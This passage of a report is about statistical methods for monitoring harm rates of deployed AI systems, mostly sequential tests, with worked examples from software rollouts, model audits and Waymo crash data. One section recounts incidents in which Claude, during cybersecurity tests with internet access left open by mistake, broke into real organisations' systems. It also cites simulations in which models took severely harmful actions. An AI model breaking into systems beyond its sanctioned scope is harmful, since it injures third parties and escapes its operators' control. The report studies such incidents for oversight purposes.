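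The relative rates of different harms also depend on the denominator. Suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance are equally common among weekly users, but suicidal thoughts are 1.7 times as common per message, though OpenAI's definition for messages is broader because it includes implicit signs. The yearly risk can't be calculated from the weekly figures alone. It is 0.15% if the same people show suicidal indicators every week, and 7.5% if every user has the same independent risk each week.

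OpenAI measures bad responses but mostly reports how much they have fallen. It estimates that an update reduced responses that don't fully comply with its guidelines by 65% to 80% in real use, without giving the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model complied 91% of the time and its predecessor 77%. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Experts who rated the responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even the count of bad responses depends partly on the raters' judgment.

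Detector errors also matter when harmful events are rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the number of harmful conversations doubles, the number of flags rises by only 9%. In a test for a doubling in flags, this would count as strong evidence of safety, so people need to review the flagged conversations before they are included in the test. OpenAI also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its tools are still changing. Each change of detector would require a new acceptable rate for a sequential test.

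### Do the 2026 cybersecurity incidents give a rate?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of them, a rate of 4.3 per 100,000 runs. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found one more such run. With transcripts as the denominator, the rate is seven in 481 million, or 1.5 per 100 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower.

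The relevant exposure is runs in which Claude had both instructions to attack something and a live internet connection. Neither total measures that, so neither gives a usable harm rate. The larger search included training exercises and many tests unrelated to hacking, where there was often little or no opportunity for a break-in. The smaller search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the run Anthropic found later. Run length also matters, since the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each.

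The numerator is also uncertain. The seven runs make up four incidents, because four runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. All four incidents happened in test environments from a single supplier, where internet access was open by mistake, so a test that counts independent faults might treat the seven break-ins as little more than one. There may also be undiscovered incidents, since the two victims Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

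Anthropic then simulated similar conditions, with the number of runs as a clear denominator. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the simulation is designed to provoke such actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The harm rate in deployment is the frequency of those conditions multiplied by the probability of harm when they occur, and the simulation gives a rough idea of the probability but not the frequency.

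### What NIST found

Missing denominators are part of a wider problem. NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, draws on three workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes.

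Participants said that monitoring had no trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that the incidents recorded depend heavily on news coverage. Exposure is also hard to observe, because developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, and employers may not know which AI services their staff use on personal devices.

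This method is good for finding problems but can't show how common they are, because it records what participants and authors chose to mention. One open question on the list is how often to monitor. An anytime-valid test makes that question less pressing but doesn't fix missing exposure data.

### Do reporting laws require exposure data?

Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the legal duties to report AI incidents as of May 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to a few frontier developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. An incident in which an agent deletes a customer's files would normally fall far below the California and New York thresholds.

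All these duties concern individual incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues describe no requirement to report how much the systems were used. None of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports. The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models to monitor them after release, which includes collecting and analysing relevant data. These data could include exposure, but neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse them.

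US reporting rules for automated vehicles are older, but they also leave out exposure. Lin and colleagues note that the national crash-reporting order can produce several reports of one crash and does not adjust for exposure, so analysts have to get vehicle miles from elsewhere. A legislature that wanted harm rates from AI developers could require each report to include three more items: the amount of use since the last report, in a unit suited to the harm; the number of separate faults; and any change in how the company detects incidents.

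## What have sequential tests achieved on deployed software and AI models?

Engineers have run sequential tests on live software for years, and researchers have since adapted them to AI models. Nearly all of this work monitors outputs, not harms. An output monitor measures how often a system gives a bad answer or takes a bad action. A harm monitor measures how often people suffer as a result, per unit of exposure. The two are connected:

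$$\frac{\text{harm events}}{\text{user-day}} = \frac{\text{outputs}}{\text{user-day}} \times \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{output}} \times \frac{\text{harm events}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the fictional file-managing agent issues 100 commands per user-day, one command in 100,000 is an unauthorised deletion, and backups save the file nine times out of ten. The harm rate is then 1 per 10,000 user-days, which the company accepts. If customers cut back on backups and lose the file two times out of ten, the harm rate doubles while the rate of errors per output stays the same. An output monitor would not detect this change, but it is faster because people or software can often judge an output immediately, without months of follow-up.

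### Software releases

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at the ride-hailing company Uber that ties the pace of a rollout to a sequential test. A typical rollout gives a new feature to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the last stage, an equally large random group keeps the old version. The two groups need to be the same size because the stages happen on different days. If the new version's share of the data grew during a bad week, it would look worse than the old one in the pooled data even if the two did equally well every day.

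The test uses a mixture of likelihood ratios, in which a normal distribution with variance $\tau$ gives the weights for the possible differences between the groups. If the observed difference is $d$ and its variance is $V$, the test signals when

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\tau}}\;\exp\left(\frac{\tau d^2}{2V(V+\tau)}\right) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose 70% of sessions normally end in an order, each group has 5,000 independent sessions, and $\tau$ is set for a typical difference of 3.5 percentage points. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the test signals when the observed difference reaches 2.8 points. A single ordinary test would need only 1.8 points, but it is valid for only one look at the data.

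Sessions aren't independent, because the same person opens the app many times. When Zhao and colleagues randomly split users into two groups with no real difference and checked every hour for a week, the uncorrected test raised too many false alarms. They then divided the users into ten parts, recalculated the result with each part left out in turn, and estimated $V$ from how much the ten results varied. This brought the false alarm rate below 5%.

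They also compared rules for deciding how far to widen the rollout each day. A fixed schedule does not depend on the data. A power-based rule sets the sample size to what is needed to detect a stated difference. A risk-based rule sets the next stage as large as possible while keeping the estimated probability of exceeding a loss limit below 10%. The results below come from 200 simulated rollouts per rule, which used real session data with an artificial change averaging 5%, except for the second-to-last column, which comes from rollouts without the change.

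| Rule | Hours to detection | Sample size at detection | Hours to full rollout if harmless | Harmful rollouts exceeding the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slower | 58 | 11,126 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed schedule, faster | 52 | 10,981 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 9,282 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 9,438 | 52 | 12% |

Every rule detected at least 97% of the changes, with false alarms in no more than 1.5% of harmless rollouts. The risk-based rule was faster than the slower schedule in both directions and no more likely to exceed the loss limit. But Zhao and colleagues looked for changes in an event that occurs in most sessions. A harm that occurs in one session in 10,000 would be expected only about once in samples of this size, so a rollout without one would provide almost no evidence about its rate.

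The streaming company Netflix gives a release candidate to a small random group of users and compares them with a group on the existing version. Its engineers used to apply tests designed to be run once, but developers kept rerunning them to catch faults early. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) replaced these with a sequential test that compares whole distributions, because comparing only averages can miss the worst faults. If most videos start slightly faster but a few take far longer, the average delay may not change, even though the users with the slowest connections are the most likely to leave.

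The test draws a band around each version's distribution that remains valid each time the data are checked, and signals when the two bands don't overlap at one or more points. In one case it detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test signalled after 11 seconds, while the older method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

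For the playback failures, Lindon and colleagues compared the gaps between successful starts, which got longer when videos failed. Their likelihood includes the unfinished (censored) gap since the latest start, but their test uses only completed gaps. If a release stopped all playback from the outset, no gap would be completed, so the test would have no data from that release to compare.

Comparing whole distributions also takes a lot of data. At Netflix's 1% false-alarm level, a test of this kind on the gaps between harm events would need roughly 1,000 events across two equal groups to detect that an AI agent's new version had doubled a constant harm rate. A likelihood ratio test designed for a doubling would need about 80. Netflix can collect enough data for the distribution test because its users start videos all the time.

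### Has a model's error rate risen?

Machine learning researchers have long tested whether the data reaching a model have changed since training, but many such changes do no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test whether the model's average error has risen by more than a tolerance. Wald's SPRT requires knowing how the data are distributed under both hypotheses, so they instead use a method that assumes only that the test outputs are independent and that the penalty for each error has an upper limit.

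Before release, they calculate an upper confidence bound $U$ on the model's error from a fixed set of labelled examples. After release, they keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ that is valid at every look, and the test signals when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the model got 10% of 1,000 examples wrong before release, $U$ might be 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm comes when the data show with confidence that the error is above 17.5%. Uncertainty about the baseline therefore makes the test slower, but it doesn't cause extra false alarms.

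Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Shifting the digits' position consistently raised the error by more than the 10-point tolerance. Blurring them or drawing zigzags over them did not, although people would probably find shifted digits the easiest of the three to read. A test for any change in the data could have raised an alarm for all three distortions.

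As in an SPRT, a long good record delays detection, here because the error is averaged over all outputs since release. If a model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 outputs and 20% of later ones, the average doesn't reach 15% until another 1,000 outputs. One remedy is to start a new test at every output and raise an alarm when any test does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the first false alarm takes at least $1/\delta$ outputs on average, where $\delta$ is each test's false-alarm probability. At the usual 5%, that minimum is only 20 outputs, so $\delta$ would have to be far smaller.

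The method also needs correct labels. They can arrive late, but the method can't use an output until it has the label. If users report wrong answers quickly but take weeks to confirm right ones, the early data will overstate the error rate, as happened when a test left out deployments whose outcomes were pending.

Human labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many automatic ones. Their estimate of the error at each step is

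$$\hat R = \eta\, a_U + (h - \eta\, a_L)$$

Here $a_U$ is the error rate that an automatic judge finds in outputs without human labels, $h$ is the rate that people find in labelled outputs, and $a_L$ is the rate that the judge finds in those same labelled outputs. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the judge finds errors in 12% of the unlabelled outputs. If it finds errors in 10% of the labelled outputs and people find them in 13%, the judge's rate is three percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 15%.

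A bad judge makes this estimate noisy but not biased, as long as people label a random sample. User complaints can't replace that sample, because they come mostly from conversations that went wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model answering exam and common-sense questions, with one human label and 15 automatic ones at each step. From step 200 they mixed in questions the model could not answer. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method signalled at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. It signalled at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the judge and $\eta$ adapted to the data.

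The gain is modest. Even in the fastest case, the model gave about 2,700 answers between exceeding the limit and triggering the alarm. The default false-alarm allowance in these experiments was also 25% rather than the usual 5%, and a lower allowance would have delayed every alarm.

### Has a model's behaviour changed?

An outside auditor may have no access to users or correct answers, only to the model itself. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the approved version of a model and the current one, and software scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier prompts how to tell the two sets of scores apart. For each new prompt, with scores $b$ for the approved version and $b'$ for the current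 one, the evidence is multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The network is fixed before it sees the new scores. If the two versions behave alike, the top line averages 1, so with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of zero the usual threshold of 20 keeps false alarms below 5%. A positive $\varepsilon$ shrinks every factor a little, which allows for small differences the auditor will accept.

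Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, making ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, one of the three, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. The false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 further on ordinary tasks. The test detected all five resulting models when its tolerance was just large enough to ignore a change in sampling settings. The most toxic model, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Harmless-looking updates are therefore worth auditing.

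A separate translation test compared Llama 3 with a specialist multilingual model and raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 examples, even though the specialist model was better. The alarm means that behaviour has changed, and someone still has to find out whether it got worse.

The audit's results also depend on the chosen prompts. Richter and colleagues say it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only particular inputs trigger. It can also miss rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, there is a 67% chance that 4,000 prompts will produce no dangerous answers. And because the audit doesn't involve real users, it would not detect whether they had begun using the model in riskier ways.

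### From individual reports to systematic harm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to monitoring harm itself. It uses people's reports of bad experiences with a system to test whether any group, such as women over 65, suffers disproportionately. The test signals when a group's share of the reports is more than $\beta$ times its share of the system's users, so the operators of the database of reports need to know each group's share of the users.

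People may report too much or too little, so this excess need not reflect more harm. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that any group's ratio of reports to harm is at most $b$ times the ratio for the whole population. The group's true risk is then at least $\beta/b$ times the average. If a group has 1.75 times its share of reports and no group over-reports by more than 25%, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. Checking the assumed limit requires data other than the reports.

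They offer two algorithms. The first, a *sequential Z-test*, counts each group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds $\beta$ times the expected number by a set margin, which grows more slowly than the count. It has an exact version and a faster approximate one. The second algorithm keeps a running measure of evidence and multiplies it after each report, as a bet multiplies a gambler's money. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and $\beta$ is 2, so its reports should be at most 20% of the total. A report from the group might multiply the evidence by 1.8 and any other report by 0.8. These multipliers average 1 when exactly 20% of reports come from the group. The algorithm adjusts them based on earlier reports. Both algorithms use stricter thresholds when there are more groups, so that the limit on false alarms applies to all the groups together.

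Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, using 29 groups, $\beta = 2$ and a false-alarm limit of 10%. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. The approximate Z-test flagged them after 34 reports and the exact Z-test after 69. These detection times benefit from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

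A harder test used real US mortgage decisions from 2019 and simulated complaints from rejected applicants. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the betting test flagged a group after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained, and the flagged groups had about 1.7 times the average risk. Raising $\beta$ to 1.6 raised the number of reports to between 1,688 and 4,157. The approximate Z-test was much faster but less reliable. With $\beta$ at 1.6 and complaints coming mainly from applicants in poor financial health, the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

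This method has two problems when applied to an AI rollout. If harm doubles for everyone, each group's share of reports stays the same, so the method raises no alarm. It can also raise false alarms when groups start using the system at different times. Suppose two groups of 1,000 users face the same constant risk, but one has used the system for six months and the other for one month. The first group will supply about 86% of the reports but makes up only 50% of the users, so its share of reports is 1.7 times its share of users. Using each group's share of exposure instead of its share of users would fix this second problem if the risk is constant over time.

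### Alarms that never stop

All these guarantees depend on assumptions, and *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows how badly a monitor can fail when they don't hold. Han and Qu studied AI models that forecast electricity, traffic, weather and similar data. A separate algorithm corrected the forecasts as new data arrived, and a sequential test tracked the size of the errors. When the test signalled, the system made the corrections adapt faster.

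The test assumed that the errors were *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same errors is equally likely. On artificial data that met this assumption, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. On the real data, all 135 runs did, although a valid 5% limit would allow about seven on average. Real changes in the weather or traffic may have caused some of these alarms, but when Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data with no changes, all 60 runs still raised alarms. Something in the system was therefore breaking the assumption, but Han and Qu did not isolate which part.

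The automatic response then made the forecasts worse. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the correction algorithm in its fast-adapting state, and the peak forecast error was about 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the corrections became unstable in every run.

This result is stronger evidence against assuming exchangeability than against sequential tests in general. The SPRT for harm rates doesn't need exchangeability, although it can still fail if one faulty update harms many users at once. Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data with no excess and publishing the number of alarms. An AI company could do this with simulated harm events before a launch.

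### Can a simple threshold do as well?

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues question whether sequential tests are worth using for a different task, raising an alarm if a language model's text is going wrong while the model is still writing it. In their method, another model scores the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold chosen in advance from labelled examples. On mathematical problems and on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, this monitor was competitive with more elaborate ones based on sequential tests. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that the threshold caught problems earlier than a competing method.

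The likely reason is that a company can collect thousands of finished answers and count how many would have triggered a false alarm at any point under a given threshold. This accounts for repeated looks without any theory. A company has no such collection of past rollouts of the same agent, so it can't set a threshold for a harm-rate test this way. Simulated rollouts could help, but only to the extent that they accurately represent how harms occur.

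### What no one has yet tested

The studies differ in what they count and in how they treat users who start at different times.

| Study | What it measures | Staggered entry | Censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Outcomes per session | Adds users in stages, ignores time since entry | No |
| Lindon and colleagues | Delay per video; gaps between starts | Compares random groups over the same period, ignores time since entry | In the likelihood but not the test |
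| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Errors per output | No | No, waits for labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Errors per output | No | No |
| Richter and colleagues | Scores per output on chosen prompts | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Dai and colleagues | Each group's share of harm reports | No | No |
| Han and Qu | Forecast error per time step | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Safety of a single answer as it is written | Does not arise | Does not arise |

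None of these tests measures harm per unit of exposure. No published study appears to apply an SPRT with censored follow-up to harms from general-purpose AI. The evidence that such a test would work therefore comes from its mathematics and from medicine, and its performance on real AI harms is unknown.

Even simpler monitoring is uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper proposes that hospitals replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have stated error rates. The proposal covers only predictive models, such as those that produce diagnoses and risk scores. It leaves out language models because monitoring is still unsolved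 even for the simpler systems.

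## What does the test show when several rollouts are combined?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes counts of harm, the corresponding exposure and a human benchmark. Its service opened in different cities in different years. Few other AI rollouts have a public record complete enough for an SPRT, although a robotaxi is not a general-purpose AI system.

### Five cities with different start dates

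Waymo counts a crash as serious if it kills or seriously injures anyone, inside or outside its vehicle and regardless of fault. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, date the public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. Their data for Austin begin in 2024. Release notes from Waymo (2025) include driverless miles in Atlanta by March 2025. These are the figures through June 2026:

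| City | Driverless from | Miles (millions) | Waymo's serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Serious crashes | Expected at the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 2 | 32.6 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | by March 2025 | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.9 |

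The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's rounded rates and percentages. Only one set of counts fits them. In Phoenix, for example, the rate is 89.5% below the benchmark, so one actual crash corresponds to 1/0.105, or 9.5, crashes at the benchmark rate. The totals also match Waymo's statement that it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

The exposure is uneven, and much of it is recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. In Austin, about half of the miles come from those six months.

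### Testing each city separately

The following tests illustrate the method and are not Waymo's own analysis. Their hypotheses were chosen after the data were public, so the usual 5% and 10% error limits don't strictly apply.

The first test compares the benchmark rate with double that rate. The constant-rate formula gives a log ratio of 0.693 times the number of crashes, minus the expected number. The second test, for a benefit, compares the benchmark rate with half that rate. Its log ratio is half the expected number, minus 0.693 times the number of crashes.

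| City | Benchmark against double | Benchmark against half |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −8.8 | 4.1 |
| San Francisco | −31.2 | 14.9 |
| Los Angeles | −10.1 | 5.0 |
| Austin | −3.6 | 1.8 |
| Atlanta | −1.9 | 0.9 |

With a lower boundary of −2.25, the first test accepts the benchmark rate over twice that rate everywhere except Atlanta, which has too few miles for a decision. Atlanta would need 10.2 million miles without a serious crash. At its spring 2026 pace, it would have reached that distance about six weeks after the end of June.

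No city could have triggered an alarm earlier, regardless of when its crashes happened. Each city had at most two serious crashes, so its log ratio could never have exceeded 1.4, and an alarm requires about 3.

In the second test, Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles cross the alarm-only boundary of 3.0, and crossing it here signals a benefit. Austin and Atlanta remain undecided, even though neither has had a serious crash. Austin would need about 35 million miles without one to cross the boundary.

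The counts could still rise because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. One case added later in Austin would not change the first test's result, but two would make it undecided again.

### Three ways to combine the evidence

**Multiplying the likelihood ratios** means adding their logarithms. For the second test, the total is 26.7, which is overwhelming evidence for "every city has half the benchmark rate" over "every city has the benchmark rate". San Francisco alone contributes 14.9 of that, so the total doesn't show that each city has a lower rate. Multiplication suits cases where all the deployments probably share the same benefit or fault.

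Multiplying the ratios also requires independence, or at least that each new ratio averages no more than 1 given everything already known. Suppose two cities always get the same ratio, which has a 5% chance of being 20 and is otherwise zero. Each ratio averages 1, but their product is 400 in 5% of cases and so averages 20, because the same evidence is counted twice.

**Averaging the ratios** avoids this problem, because the average of several quantities with mean 1 also has mean 1, even when they depend on each other. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that when the ratios may depend on each other in any way, essentially no other rule that treats them all alike does better. For the five cities, the logarithm of the average is 13.3, which is evidence that at least one city differs from the benchmark. Almost all of this evidence comes from San Francisco.

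*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) shows that, under continuous monitoring, averaging the ratios is safe only if each one remains valid given all the information people use to decide when to stop. In one example, a measure of evidence that should average at most 1 averaged 1.39, because the stopping rule used details of the data that the measure had discarded. The same could happen if a company tested Phoenix on Phoenix data alone but chose when to stop by watching San Francisco, where new software arrived a week earlier. Choe and Ramdas offer a correction, but it gives up some of the evidence.

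**Testing each city separately** identifies which one differs, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance by five, which raises the threshold from 20 to 100, or 4.6 on the log scale. San Francisco and Los Angeles still show a benefit, but Phoenix, at 4.1, no longer does, despite having the most miles.

This correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it requires more data as the number of deployments grows. With 100 deployments, the threshold is 2,000. For the fictional money-transfer agent, the average exposure needed to detect a doubled rate would rise from 7.8 million to 19.7 million user-days per deployment.

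A company that can investigate a few false alarms might instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) does this for SPRTs by lowering the threshold after each alarm. For five tests with any kind of dependence, its formula gives thresholds of 144 for the strongest result, 72 for the second and 48 for the third. The ratios are about 3 million for San Francisco, 150 for Los Angeles and 59 for Phoenix, so all three exceed their thresholds. In the paper's simulations, the method needed 45% to 65% less data on average than fixed-sample tests.

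Monitors that restart after each alarm need a different kind of limit on errors, because each will eventually raise a false alarm. If 100 monitors each averaged one false alarm every 1,000 weeks, the company would average one every ten weeks. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes dividing the error measure by the expected monitoring time, so that the limit on errors grows as monitoring continues.

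### How pooling can hide a bad new city

Suppose a fictional sixth city opens, and the benchmark predicts two serious crashes there. It has eight. Waymo's combined record would then be 11 crashes against about 60 expected, still 82% below the benchmark. The number of crashes that the new city needs for an alarm in the doubling test depends on how the company combines the data:

| Method | Serious crashes in the new city before an alarm |
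|---|---|
| New city alone, no correction | 8 |
| New city alone, corrected for six tests | 10 |
| Average of the six ratios | 10 |
| All six cities pooled | 88 |

The average performs as well as the corrected separate tests because one very large ratio is enough to raise it. The company can use unequal weights as long as it fixes them in advance. If the new city had half the total weight, nine crashes would be enough.

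Waymo publishes results by city, but it leaves cities with too few miles out of both the charts and the combined figure. In mid-2025, it left out Atlanta. Waymo says its service opened to riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026, but neither city is in the five-city analysis it published that September. A city with a human benchmark of 0.2 serious crashes per million miles would need about 11 million miles without a serious crash before the first test accepted the benchmark rate.

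Even if a company pools the crashes, it should calculate the expected number separately for each city. The human benchmark is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Moving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would therefore raise the expected number of serious crashes even if the cars drove as safely as people in both places. With a single benchmark fixed before the move, this increase could trigger a false alarm.

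### Software shared between cities

Pooling is more useful when the danger is a fault in software that every city receives. Suppose a new release raised the serious-crash rate in every city from the human benchmark to twice that. At the fleet's spring 2026 pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, a new alarm-only test of that release would take about nine weeks on average with data from all five cities, compared with nearly three years with data from Atlanta alone.

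The test has to restart. If the company continued the pooled record from 2020, the alarm would take about three and a half years to sound at the same pace. A company could run one test for each city and one for each release, and divide its false-alarm allowance among them.

Waymo combines all software releases in its published comparisons. It argues that smaller groups would reduce statistical power, and that recent releases dominate the total anyway because mileage has grown so fast. It uses other methods to evaluate each release before deployment. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating the overall effect on road safety, but it is a slow way to find one bad release.

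Multiplying the cities' likelihood ratios can be valid even when the cities share software. If every city's crash rate stays at the benchmark given everything that has happened so far, and crashes in different cities occur separately, the product averages 1. But if one network failure caused crashes in three cities at the same moment, the product would overstate the evidence, as it does when one fault produces several reports.

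The shared software also gives some reason to expect similar results in a new city. When the Atlanta results appeared in June 2026, Waymo (2026) emphasised the consistency between cities and quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who said that it strengthened the conclusions. But Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to future locations. For example, the current cities get almost no snow, so all five records together contain hardly any evidence about driving in it.

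### What repeated updates do to a 95% interval

Waymo updated its safety page ten times from September 2024 to September 2026, each time giving 95% intervals with no correction for repeated looks. Pocock's calculations suggest that each comparison would have about a 19% chance of at least one false finding over ten equally spaced looks. That figure is only a rough guide, because Waymo's looks were not equally spaced and some counts are tiny. The latest update also includes 23 comparisons by outcome and location, plus others by type of crash.

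Repeated looks hardly affect the combined result. With three serious crashes against about 58 expected, an ordinary 95% interval puts the reduction at 85% or more. Lindon and Kallus's anytime-valid formula, with the same tuning constant as before, puts it at 81% or more. (Both treat the benchmark as exact.)

Austin had no serious crashes, against 3.6 expected. An ordinary interval for zero crashes extends to 3.7, so the reduction narrowly misses statistical significance. An analyst using ordinary intervals would call it significant after about 600,000 more miles without a serious crash. An anytime-valid interval extends to 4.7, so an analyst using one would need about 7 million such miles.

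Changes in method between updates are a separate problem. In October 2024, Waymo began to weight its human benchmarks by where its cars drive, which raised them by 18% to 29% because riders go to busier areas with more crashes. In the same update, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added to its own total. The changes are sensible, and Waymo credits outside readers with prompting some of them. But a company that improves its benchmark halfway through a sequential test should report the result under both the old and new versions.

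Reporting rules can change too. In June 2025, US regulators stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. No benchmark for human drivers used the new reporting threshold, so Waymo dropped its comparison for crashes with any property damage. An SPRT on those crashes would also have had to stop then.

### How reliable is the human benchmark?

Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage-only crashes are not reported to the police. It corrects its human benchmark for this underreporting when comparing crashes with injuries of any severity. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. It makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so unreported crashes by human drivers would make its advantage in those categories look smaller than it is.

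Teoh and colleagues avoided a correction by reading the crash reports and counting each incident that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Through 2024, driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Austin had only two crashes, too few to support much of a conclusion.

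In San Francisco, the benchmark depends heavily on the area chosen. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. If the benchmark for serious crashes were too high by the same factor of 3.6, San Francisco's log ratio in the second test would fall from 14.9 to about 3.1, barely above the boundary. The combined result for the five cities would reverse only if the benchmark were more than five times too high.

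Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with the newest human-driven cars.

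A benchmark can also mislead if its unit differs from that of the fleet data. Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes, and the average police-reported crash in the US involves about 1.8 vehicles. If an analyst compared Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile, a fleet as safe as human drivers would seem about 1.8 times as dangerous. An alarm-only test for a doubled rate would then be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

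### Critics and replies

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include crashes by impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. A stricter test could treat half the human rate as acceptable and the full human rate as excessive. This is the second test with its signs reversed, so Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles would pass and the other two would stay undecided.

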